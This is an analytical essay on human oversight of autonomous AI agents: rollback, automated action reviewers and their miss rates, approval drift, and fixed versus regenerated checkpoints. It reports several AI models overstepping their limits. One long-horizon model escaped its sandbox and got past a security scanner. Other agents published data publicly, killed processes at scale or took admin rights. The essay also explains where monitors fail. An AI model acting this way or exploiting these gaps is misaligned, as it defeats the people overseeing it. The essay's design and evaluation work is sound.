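Many scaffolds save an agent's state as it works so that they can roll back to an earlier point after an error. Engineers also call these saved states checkpoints, although nobody reviews the agent's work at them. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together, so that what the agent remembers matches what is on the disk. It also keeps a record of earlier attempts for the agent to use.

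Rollback doesn't undo actions outside the system, so a restored agent may repeat them, for example by paying the same invoice twice. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guarantees an outside action happens exactly once. A restored agent doesn't remember acting and writes its next request slightly differently, so the outside service treats the request as new. In a small test with simulated services, all ten restored runs repeated an action they had already completed, while none of ten runs without a restore did.

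The scaffold can reduce this risk by recording outside actions separately and checking the record before it repeats one. Joshi recommends writing the entry before the action runs, so that a crash can't erase the evidence. *ResearchGym* (2026), which resumes research runs of 12 to 24 hours, removes unfinished tool calls from the saved conversation to avoid confusing the model. That is reasonable for most experiments, but it could be risky in the database job, where an "unfinished" deletion might have taken effect.

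For actions that the scaffold can't roll back, database research offers a technique called compensation, which *POLAR* (2026) traces to the saga pattern of 1987. The designer pairs each step with another that counteracts it, and after a failure the system runs the counteracting steps in reverse order. To undo the move of the order service, the agent would have to copy the new orders to the old database before switching the service back to it. Nobody had prepared that step, because the original plan didn't include replication.

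An agent can compensate for an outside effect and still leave damage. In one of Huang and colleagues' cases, a cancellation arrived after the agent had caused such an effect. The agent compensated for it correctly but failed a check that it had preserved other work. People can also lose track of which state is current. After two restarts, one user in Yan's incidents found an old saved state with a Continue button and didn't press it, because doing so might have repeated work with real effects.

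It is better to stop an agent at a safe point, where there is little to repair because no write is half finished, no other agent is waiting and the services agree about where the data is. Unless harm is already under way, a stop request can let the agent reach the next such point. Orseau and Armstrong's interruption policy allows for this. For example, a robot at the edge of a cliff can back away before it stops.

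Safe stopping points change when the plan changes. Once the agent had chosen replication, the most important one was just before it moved the order service. The agent needed to stop there and ask, because the engineer had no reason to be awake to interrupt it.

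## Can an automated reviewer replace the planned checkpoint?

An automated reviewer is a separate model that approves or blocks an agent's proposed actions in place of a person. It would have been available at 6 a.m. on Saturday, when nobody was awake to stop the agent from moving the order service. It doesn't tire after 50 requests, and it can block an action that the engineer never thought to put on a list. But it has to infer what she has agreed to, and if it gets that wrong, it may approve an action it has correctly identified as dangerous.

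### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode applies fixed rules before it uses a model. As Anthropic described it in March 2026, auto mode allows tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and actions the user has specifically permitted. It ignores the user's broadest permissions, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most damaging commands skip review. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse through version control. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and starting subagents, goes to a classifier.

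The classifier works in two stages. First, a fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, outputs yes or no without reasoning. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning step by step. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the filter alone blocked 8.5 percent of benign actions, and the second stage cut this to 0.4 percent.

Both stages receive only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes tool results so that malicious text in a file or web page can't reach the classifier. When Anthropic put both back, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. When it received tool calls alone, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. Without tool results,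 the classifier can't check where a fact came from. For example, if the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never named it, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job ID or invented it.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way. Three consecutive blocks, or twenty in a session, bring in a person. In March, an unattended run ended at that point because there was nobody to ask. According to Anthropic's documentation as of November, Claude Code now refuses the action and lets the agent keep working. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, a run of 1,645 actions would have about seven false alarms, so false alarms alone would rarely reach the limit.

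Auto mode also encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions explicitly depend on them. This removes some of the checkpoints best suited to work that has departed from its plan. In auto mode, the agent in the database job would have been less likely to ask on Friday night whether replication was acceptable.

### Review at the edge of a sandbox

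OpenAI's Codex normally works in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. It must request approval for any action that exceeds those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature, released in April, that sends those requests to a separate agent instead of the user, but actions inside the sandbox get no review.

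In a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions from internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Auto-review therefore cut the number of requests reaching a person from 720 to three, which is few enough to read. However, the snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

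Auto-review receives more information than auto mode's classifier. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. In the database job, it could in principle have discovered that replication ran in only one direction. But the extra information also gives a persuasive agent or a malicious file more influence over the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, misled it into approving some commands.

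The sandbox boundary is itself a planned checkpoint, the kind that depends least on the agent's path. Auto-review replaces the person who reviews actions at that boundary but doesn't move the boundary, so someone still has to decide in advance what belongs inside the sandbox.

### How many dangerous actions get through

Published miss rates vary widely depending on what the testers counted as a dangerous action. The most critical result comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested auto mode in April on 128 requests where the user's goal was clear but the exact target, the extent of the effects or the level of risk was not.

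| Reviewer | Dangerous actions in the test | Share missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auto mode, March | 52 overeager actions from real sessions at Anthropic | 17% |
| Auto mode, March | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, August | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands planted in testers' sessions | 11% |
| Auto mode, tested by Ji and colleagues | Overreaching actions among 253 changes made on ambiguous requests | 81.0% |
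| Auto-review, April | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Auto-review, April | Synthetic attacks through instructions hidden in what the agent reads | 0.7% |

The August figure comes from the other half of the tester study, in which people refused 13.6 percent of the planted commands. Anthropic ran auto mode on the same 1,053 commands, and it blocked 937 of them. Its block rate didn't fall as sessions grew longer. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. Neither stopped the remaining 110. Adding routine prompts to auto mode would therefore have raised the total blocked only from 937 to 943, though a person who received only a few doubtful requests might do better.

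The planted commands were obviously dangerous and nobody had asked for them, so the study tests whether a reviewer recognizes danger but hardly tests whether it can tell what the user has authorized. The 52 overeager actions are a better test of authorization, but the reviewer missed about nine of them (17 percent), which is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. These actions also come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

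Ji and colleagues' result is closer to what happens after divergence, when an agent has to act on a request that doesn't cover its situation. In their test, 36.8 percent of the changes never reached the classifier because the agent made them by editing project files, which auto mode doesn't review. When the command-line tool it expected was unavailable, the agent often edited files to get the same effect. But these unreviewed edits explain only part of the misses. Of the 160 actions it did judge, the classifier missed 70.3 percent of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the acceptable ones. The test deliberately concentrated on hard cases, and Anthropic has changed the system since, so the 81 percent figure isn't an estimate for ordinary work.

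Even a low miss rate adds up over a long task. If an agent attempts ten dangerous actions and the reviewer has an independent 11 percent chance of missing each one, the chance that it misses at least one is 69 percent.

Results under deliberate attack are better. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, found that the classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic also commissioned, made 720 attempts to hijack agents through what they read. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without a reviewer, attacks succeeded 19.03 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol but only 0.09 percent against the latest Claude models, so most of Claude's protection came from the models themselves. Willison still prefers to keep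 agents away from data and tools that could do harm, because frontier models are very good at finding ways through firewalls when they treat the source of their instructions as trusted.

### Comparing harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared harm under auto mode and manual approval. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic analyze their data. A model rated each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions, 2.4 percent of those in auto mode and 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that rated at least 7 out of 10 in severity, equivalent to deleting rows from a production database.

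The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose users run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and ten in each contain serious unrequested harm. If the systems flag 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3 and 2.4 percent, even though serious harm is equally common in both modes. Anthropic reports neither the number of sessions nor how often its systems flagged sessions in each mode.

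Users also chose the mode, since auto mode was still optional in those months. Anthropic had advised people to keep reviewing changes to high-stakes infrastructure themselves, so anyone who followed this advice would have used manual approval for the work with the most potential for severe harm. Selection could also have made auto mode look worse, because its sessions may run longer and give the agent more chances to do damage. The difference went in the same direction at every severity Anthropic tested, which makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't correct for selection.

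The rating may also make auto mode look better than it is. Auto mode's classifier sometimes concludes too readily that a user asked for something. If the model that rated the sessions does the same, it will count some of the classifier's mistakes as harm the user requested and leave them out of the 2.4 percent.

### When an old approval looks like consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the dangerous action, such as a deletion or a command that overwrites a shared project's history, but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. One user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, which doesn't authorize overwriting history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as permission for the next one.

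The results for the two stages fit this explanation. The fast filter missed only 6.6 percent of the 52 overeager actions, while the whole system missed 17 percent. So the filter had flagged more than half of the actions that got through, and the reasoning stage then released them. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change that was worth its side effects.

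This error is especially serious once an agent has left its expected path, because a change of plan can take an action outside the scope of an approval whose wording stays the same. By 6 a.m. on Saturday, the record of the database job contained the engineer's request to move the customer database and her approval of the record counts. Auto mode blocks production migrations by default, so the classifier would probably have flagged the move of the order service. It would then have had to decide whether she had consented. Her two messages would have seemed to show that she had, but neither covered giving up the company's ability to return to the old database. She had given her approval at the stage gate without being told anything about replication, yet that approval would have made the later action look better authorized.

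Auto-review faces the same problem of interpreting what a user agreed to. OpenAI explains in a post on running Codex safely that the reviewer may approve even high-risk actions if the user has authorized them sufficiently. In tests reported in *Ajar* (2026), auto mode allowed every tool call tried when the instruction for it was in the user's own message. Its designers partly intended this, since users are entitled to authorize actions, but it leaves little protection when a message no longer reflects what the user wants.

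Both companies now define approvals narrowly. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user who wants to lift a block has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" isn't enough unless the user also names the branch. An approval covers one action unless the user grants it as a standing permission. When a user of OpenAI's Codex overrides a denial, the approval covers one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer examines the retry again.

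These rules limit how far an approval can spread from one action to another, but they don't help when the action stays the same and the facts change. Suppose the engineer writes on Friday, "Delete the old customer table once you've finished the copy." On Saturday her colleague imports 3,000 customers into that table, and on Sunday the agent proposes to delete it. Her message names the action and the target, and the agent hasn't used the approval yet. The classifier doesn't receive tool results, so it has no evidence that the table has changed since she wrote. To catch the mistake, a reviewer would have to compare the situation she approved with the present one. Claude Code makes a similar check in one case. Before running a command that would discard unsaved changes to code, it checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier.

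### The same command can do different things

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that gives reviewers that kind of evidence for shell commands in general. Caper runs each proposed command in an isolated environment and records which files it changes, which protected data it reads and which connections it attempts. A model then compares these effects with the user's request. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the environment to its earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

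In one test, a user asked the agent to run a project's database migration, but the migration command also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed it because it was the exact command the user had requested. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewer blocked the command for losing data without a backup. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration.

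On 682 tasks, 14.8 percent of runs with auto mode ended in harm, compared with 19.7 percent with no approval and 6.7 percent with Caper. A second test hid harmful behavior inside an ordinary-looking tool and paired each dangerous task with a twin that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. When Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7 to 6.9 percent. A more cautious reviewer that saw the full conversation but no record of effects reduced the share to 17.6 percent, but it also blocked 61.8 percent of the harmless twins.

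All the runs with approval used the open model GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, and both auto mode and Caper used GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer, so the figures don't measure auto mode as Anthropic deploys it. Caper also can't rehearse everything, because it works by keeping effects inside an environment that it can restore. The moves in the database job changed live services that customers were using. The harm from moving the order service also wasn't visible in the command's immediate effects, because it built up with every new order that the old database didn't receive.

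### Judging actions or judging the trajectory

A reviewer can judge every action correctly by its own standard and still miss where the actions lead. In an example from *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (2026), a user asks an assistant to find free meeting times from a calendar, and the assistant goes on to search related emails and contact people. It has standing access to all these tools, and each step seems to follow from the one before, but the user authorized only the calendar lookup. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) also covers actions that outlast the task, such as keeping data or scheduling follow-up work that nobody authorized.

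OpenAI encountered a more serious version during limited internal use of a model trained to work autonomously for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a task in which the model was told to post its results only to Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on asked for submissions on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then submitted its work publicly.

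In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, it found a way past the scanner and openly described what it was doing, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. Auto mode's classifier would have received neither, because Anthropic withholds them to keep an agent from persuading the classifier. The classifier would have had to detect the bypass from the tool calls alone, without the model's own account of it.

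OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes before restoring it. Its models had been worse at retaining instructions during long runs, and after OpenAI trained the model specifically to retain them, it stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI also built a monitor that checks the whole trajectory for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. In March, IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) described an earlier system for OpenAI's internal coding agents, which could find harm but not prevent it because it examined sessions only after they had ended.

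OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. OpenAI doesn't give catch rates, and it notes that a replayed model doesn't always attempt the same misconduct, so some of the improvement could be due to chance. The severity ratings are also lenient. One of the missed actions was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, and it did no harm only because it timed out.

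OpenAI adds that it observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. That is a short period, and any undetected circumvention would not be counted. The post appeared on the same day as the shutdown that followed the compromise of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

A monitor that follows the whole trajectory depends on the user's instructions as much as the agent does. Auto mode's classifier treats a statement such as "wait until I review before deploying" as a block that only the user can lift, even if the agent concludes that it has met the condition. This lets the user add something close to an approval gate in conversation. But the classifier rereads the statement from the transcript each time, and Anthropic warns that compaction can remove it, in which case the agent and the classifier would both lose the instruction at once.

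In tests for *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents exceeded their authority in 87 percent of runs after a summary dropped the constraints. In their study of email deletions after compaction, Wang and colleagues also tested a remedy. They kept users' constraints in a list separate from the summary, and more than 90 percent of the constraints survived. A reviewer could use the same list.

An automated reviewer also has to stop the agent in time. *StepSafe* (2026) points out that existing monitors are trained to detect whether an action or trajectory is unsafe, but not to identify the last step at which stopping still prevents the harm. In the database job, that step was moving the order service. If a monitor flagged the problem only after clearer evidence appeared, such as orders missing from the old database, it would be too late to prevent the harm.

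OpenAI's monitor might not have paused the job, because the agent didn't bypass any constraint the engineer had stated. She never wrote that the company must be able to return to the old database. If she had, a monitor could have checked each move against that requirement and paused the agent before 6 a.m., whichever method it was using.

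## Which checkpoints should stay fixed?

A fixed gate works best when a mistake would be permanent and the dangerous act is recognizable whatever plan the agent is following. Stage gates usually fail the second condition, because a new plan can remove the step that triggers them. Action-class gates and limits on access can meet both conditions, and it makes sense to prevent anyone, including the engineer who wrote them, from waiving a few of them mid-task.

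### Deciding before anyone wants an exception

An agent that meets an obstacle can usually give a plausible reason for going around it. The reviewer tends to hear this reason late in the job, when refusing means losing work. An engineer who sets a checkpoint before the job starts has no work to lose and no explanation to weigh, so she only has to decide whether the agent should ever take that kind of action without her approval.

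Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, lists similar advantages of clear rules. Such rules are predictable, make violations easier to identify, make manipulation harder, and don't rely on the good sense of whoever follows them. It also says that rules often don't cover situations that arise.

Rules whose violations are easy to identify are also easy to audit. If every deletion of customer data needs approval, an auditor can match the deletions against the approvals. To audit a rule like "ask when in doubt", the auditor has to work out what the agent should have doubted. Amazon's cloud guidance, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, recommends logging each reviewer's identity and reasons and the time of the decision, which also establishes who is responsible. But a complete log can still mislead.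 The engineer's approval of the record counts would pass such an audit, even though she knew nothing about replication.

For acts that nobody can undo, asking every time also gives up very little. Suppose a review takes five minutes, a wrong deletion loses 10,000 minutes (about four weeks of work), and the agent rates itself 99.99 percent reliable. If that rating is correct, asking wastes four minutes on average. If the agent is really 99 percent reliable, not asking loses a net 95 minutes on average. Always asking therefore saves time overall if the agent is that overconfident in more than about 4 percent of cases. This assumes the reviewer catches every mistake. If the reviewer catches only 13.6 percent, as Anthropic's testers did, the threshold rises to about 36 percent.

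### Rules that nobody can lift during the task

Anthropic designed the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode never to approve actions subject to a hard denial. Hard denials cover sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A company's administrators can add their own hard-denial rules, which hold even when an employee asks for an exception. A user who still wants to take the action has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

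With a hard denial, auto mode's classifier doesn't have to judge whether the user has agreed to the action, which is the question it most often gets wrong. It still has to recognize that an action belongs to the denied category, so enforcement can fail even though the rule is fixed. Engineers may also work around a denial. Running the blocked command by hand makes only one exception, but switching to a mode without permission checks removes every other protection too.

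Microsoft wants to put fixed limits in the model itself. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published on 14 September 2026, would require the company's models never to resist correction or shutdown and to count any violation of the code as a failure, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). An agent that can finish a job only by breaking the code should therefore leave it unfinished.

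In *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, Gibson (2026) reports that neither users nor operators could override the red lines in Microsoft's draft code, and text from web pages and other outside sources couldn't change them. The red lines include assisting a cyberattack and using deception to evade human oversight. Subagents would have to work under limits at least as strict, which addresses the problem of subagents that never saw the original instructions. Microsoft plans to use a revised version to guide model development from 2027, so there are no results yet.

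OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar division between a fairly small set of rules, mostly prohibitions, that people using the model can't override and a larger set of defaults that they can. The fixed rules that Electric Elves users asked for worked in much the same way on a smaller scale.

| Rule | Who can lift it during the task | What enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard denial in auto mode | Nobody within auto mode, though the user can leave it | A classifier separate from the agent |
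| Red line in Microsoft's draft | Neither users nor operators | The model's own behavior |
| Hard rule in OpenAI's Model Spec | Neither users nor developers | The model's own behavior |
| Approval tier in AWS's guidance | A reviewer, one action at a time | A gateway between the agent and its tools |

The two rules written to be the hardest to lift depend on the model to follow them. That may be unavoidable for a rule against deception, because no gateway can detect deception reliably. A gateway is the better way to control database deletion.

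### What laws and guidelines fix

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act fixes the purpose of human oversight and the powers overseers must have, but not when they must check the system. It requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

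The article makes one exception, for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The organization using such a system generally may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This fixed checkpoint is well chosen because it applies to acting on the match, so it still holds if the system changes how it finds matches.

Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026) calls for organizations to define significant checkpoints that require human approval, but leaves it to them to decide exactly where those checkpoints go.

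The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) includes a companion report with ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The tenth is human oversight, which is listed separately from interruptibility and least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs). The oversight principle combines defined intervention points with approval requirements that developers relax as an agent performs well. It, too, lets whoever deploys the agent decide where each checkpoint goes.

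An agent would need a very long record to justify relaxing a gate on irreversible actions. In the example of the 10,000-minute mistake, asking for approval is worthwhile unless the error rate is below 0.05 percent. To show a rate that low with 95 percent confidence, the agent would need about 6,000 irreversible actions in a row without a mistake. Even then, the record would apply only to similar conditions. It makes much more sense to relax gates on frequent, repairable actions.

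Anthropic has argued that it is too early for rules to prescribe particular forms of oversight. It says that requiring people to approve every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that regulators should instead ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from lighter rules, but the evidence on approval fatigue supports its objection to approving everything. The objection is much weaker when approval is required only for a few irreversible actions, because intervening afterwards is too late.

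### Recognizing what can't be undone

A checkpoint based on a command's name is easy to write, but the name often doesn't show what the command will do. For example, "git push" sends code to another copy of a project, which is routine if that copy is the team's private one but could expose company secrets if it is public. Auto mode therefore checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the command runs.

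Anthropic describes three incidents inside the company that show what else a gate may need to know:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- In a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (small units of running software) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.
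- Someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control.

Uploading a report, killing a process and granting access are ordinary actions. The problems here were the upload's destination, the scale of the kill and the extent of the access. A scaffold can check each of these without relying on the agent's account. Auto mode stopped all three actions, but Anthropic selected them as successes, so they don't show how often such checks fail.

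Whether an action is reversible can be harder to look up. Deleting a customer table is reversible only while a working backup exists, so something that happens on another server can make the same command destructive. AWS advises companies to sort actions by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead, medium-risk ones go ahead with a notice to the operator, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for approval. But the company still has to do the sorting, and a fixed table of commands will misclassify the deletion either when the backup exists or when it doesn't.

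A more practical approach may be to protect the ability to recover data. The company could move deleted data to a holding area for thirty days and put the gate on any action that empties the area or shortens that period. This gate would have caught the agent that cut the backup retention period to one day. The list of gated actions also becomes shorter, because there are fewer ways to prevent recovery than to destroy data. This approach doesn't work for an email to a customer or a report on a public website, so the gate has to come before the email is sent or the report is published.

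### How many fixed gates can one person handle?

In February 2026, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of tool calls in a sample of 998,481 from its customers' agents appeared irreversible. One example was sending an email to a customer. GPT-6.1 Sol's median run on a large game used 1,645 model calls. If each included one tool call and the same share were irreversible, requiring approval for the irreversible ones would produce about 13 requests per run.

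One person could review those properly in a little over an hour, at five minutes each. Four such runs would bring about 53 requests, and Anthropic's testers were refusing only about 5 percent of dangerous commands before they had reviewed that many. OpenAI's heaviest users generate 60 hours of agent work in a day. If each run takes five hours, that would bring about 158 requests, which would take 13 hours to review. A fixed gate on every irreversible action is therefore realistic for someone with a few agents but not a dozen.

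The 0.8 percent figure is rough because Claude classified single tool calls from their context and couldn't always tell a real action from a test. The sample also gives extra weight to agents that make many calls, such as coding agents that repeatedly edit files. An agent that answers customers' emails would have a far higher share of irreversible actions. The estimate also misses harm that builds up over many actions. Moving the order service in the database job would probably have counted as reversible, because the agent could have switched it back a minute later.

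False alarms could cause more requests than irreversible actions do. If a detector of irreversible actions raised as many false alarms as auto mode's fast filter does when used alone, it would add about 139 unnecessary requests to the 13 for actions that really are irreversible.

Companies can also mistake false alarms for protection. The payroll company Gusto found that about 10 percent of its sessions in auto mode included a denial, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is effective and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But at the full classifier's false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, about 10 percent of sessions with 26 reviewed actions would include a denial even if none of the actions were dangerous. Someone would have to check what the classifier denied to know whether it stopped anything dangerous.

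The agent also loses time waiting for approval. If the 13 requests came at even intervals during an eight-hour night, the agent would reach the first in under 40 minutes and, unless it had other work, wait until morning. AWS lists approvals without timeouts as a common mistake and recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default. For an irreversible action, the safe default is to refuse, so a timeout alone doesn't get the work done. An agent can lose less time by doing all the reversible preparation first and leaving the irreversible steps for the morning.

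### A short list for the database job

The engineer could have written four fixed rules on Friday without predicting the agent's method:

- The agent needs approval for anything that deletes the old database or its backups, or shortens how long the company keeps them.
- It needs approval to change where a live service writes new data.
- It may not send customer records outside the company at all.
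- It can use only the credentials she has issued for the job.

The scaffold and the servers would have to enforce these rules, since a sentence in the agent's instructions might be lost during the weekend. The second rule would have stopped the agent by 6 a.m. on Saturday, before it moved the order service. It would also have triggered at the switch-over in her original plan, so it could have replaced that stage gate. She would have been more likely to think of this rule if she had asked what could prevent the company from going back, rather than which steps came next.

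The agent would then have waited a few hours while she slept. To decide well when she woke, she would have needed to know that replication ran in only one direction, and nobody could have written that into the request on Friday afternoon.

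## How could checkpoints be regenerated during a task?

A regenerated checkpoint is one that a person or a system adds, moves or rewrites mid-task because the plan or the situation has changed. In the database job, one-way replication became a problem only on Friday night, when the agent chose it, so only a gate set after that choice could take it into account. Researchers in robot planning faced a similar problem in 1972. A plan works only under certain conditions, and a system that has no record of those conditions can't detect when the plan needs revising.

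### Plans that record what they depend on

*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes software for a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. A program called STRIPS planned sequences of actions, such as going through a door and pushing a box, and another, PLANEX, supervised their execution. Making a new plan after every action would have dealt with most surprises but required too much computation, so PLANEX determined how much of the old plan was still usable.

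STRIPS stored each plan in a "triangle table", in which each step has a row that includes the facts the step relies on. The leftmost column contains facts that were true before the plan began. The other columns contain facts that earlier steps made true and that no step since has undone. In one example, the robot goes into the next room and pushes a box back through the door. The push relies on the box being in that room, which was true from the start, and on the robot being there, which the first step made true.

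The robot can continue from a given step if the remaining steps' requirements are already true, except for those that the steps will make true themselves. Fikes and colleagues call this set of facts a kernel. After each action, PLANEX checks the kernels from the end of the plan backwards and performs the step for the first kernel it finds to be true. It therefore skips steps that have become unnecessary and repeats steps that failed. If no kernel is true, STRIPS makes a new plan, which often needs only a few steps to rejoin the old one.

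This method has two gaps when applied to oversight. First, a stage gate attached to a skipped step would never fire. Second, the table covers only what the robot needs to reach its goal. If the goal is to have a complete new database and no old one, every condition for the deletion is met by Sunday, and PLANEX would delete the old database. To prevent this, the table would also have to include the engineer's condition that the company can go back to the old database until she agrees otherwise.

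A planner also has to choose which facts to watch, since it can't watch them all. Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998), in *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*, had their planner record the reasons for its choices and monitor only the facts behind those reasons. When one of these facts changes, the planner considers whether to add steps, remove them or switch to a different plan. Some monitors cover a whole group, so if the plan is to load every package in Pittsburgh onto a truck, the arrival of another package triggers one. A monitor on "every customer in the old database" would have caught the colleague's import of 3,000 customers, which made Friday's record count outdated.

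The planner also monitors options it has rejected. If it ruled out landing a helicopter in Washington because of bad weather, it keeps checking the weather there and may revise its plan. Approvals often depend on similar comparisons between options. If the engineer had accepted replication only because the copying tool was broken, a repaired tool would be a reason to ask her again, even though nothing about replication had changed.

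The experiments were small and mostly artificial. In plans of up to 30 steps, monitoring let the planner switch to a shorter plan when one became available, which saved planning time, though less when the change came late. When a change invalidated part of a plan, the planner produced a correct plan with monitoring and a faulty one without it. These monitors checked facts that a program could test, whereas the assumptions behind a person's approval are often vaguer. Veloso and colleagues were still working on how the planner should decide whether to respond when a monitor fired.

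### Approvals that outlast their reasons

Agent software often keeps no such record for approvals. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 security advisories (published notices of flaws) for three agent products, whose makers have since fixed the flaws. In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover what the agent did. In the other five, the approval still applied after the facts it depended on had changed, such as when someone rewrote a script after a user had approved it.

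Under the proposed remedy, the service that carries out an action checks the agent's authority at the moment the change takes effect. It must find a current approval for that exact action and confirm that the facts behind the same approval still hold. If it checked these conditions separately, two different approvals could satisfy them. Suppose a user approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and the user approves the change again but then withdraws the second approval. The first approval is still active and the second is for the current version, so both checks would pass even though no active approval covers version 8.

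Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 tasks in which an approval, or something it relied on, could change partway through. The prompt stated the authorization rule. Without a notice of the change, all five models usually finished the task by doing something unauthorized, even when they had a tool that could look it up. A timely notice prevented nearly all of these actions by GPT, Fable and Sonnet, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma.

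In a separate set of coding tasks, someone withdrew the approval for a production release 12 times. When the publishing service checked only that the code was unchanged, all 12 releases went ahead. When it also checked the approval, none did, and in 11 of the 12 cases the agents published to a test site they had separate permission to use. Marking an approval as void in a log does little unless someone tells the agent or the service refuses the action.

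### A procedure in five steps

These ideas suggest a procedure for regenerating checkpoints:

1. **Record the basis of each approval or gate.** This includes its purpose, its limits and the assumptions behind it. The purpose of the engineer's deletion gate is to keep the option of going back. One limit is that her approval would cover only this database, and one assumption is that the old database still holds every order.
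2. **Watch for changes.** The scaffold looks for a changed plan, a failed assumption, access to a new tool or account, or a new subagent.
3. **Mark the approvals that no longer apply.** The system suspends approvals that depended on whatever changed and leaves the others in force.
4. **Write new gates for the remaining work.** For each old gate whose purpose still matters, the system finds the point in the new plan where that purpose is at stake.
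5. **Show the reviewer what changed and why.** The request includes the change, the reason for it and the approvals it affects.

Step 4 depends on having recorded each gate's purpose, in effect a short statement of commander's intent. If a plan has no finished copy, "customers shouldn't depend on the new database until I've checked it" still indicates where to put the gate, while "after the copy" doesn't.

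An agent can sometimes avoid needing new gates. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) suggests that an agent first look for a good enough plan within the permissions it already has, and ask for more only if it finds none. If the agent in the database job had split the large table into pieces and kept copying, all three of the engineer's gates might still have worked.

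### The database job with regenerated gates

Suppose the engineer records the purpose of each gate on Friday afternoon. That night, the copying tool fails for the third time and the agent proposes replication. This change of plan triggers a review of her gates before the agent acts on it.

| Friday's gate | What has changed | Replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
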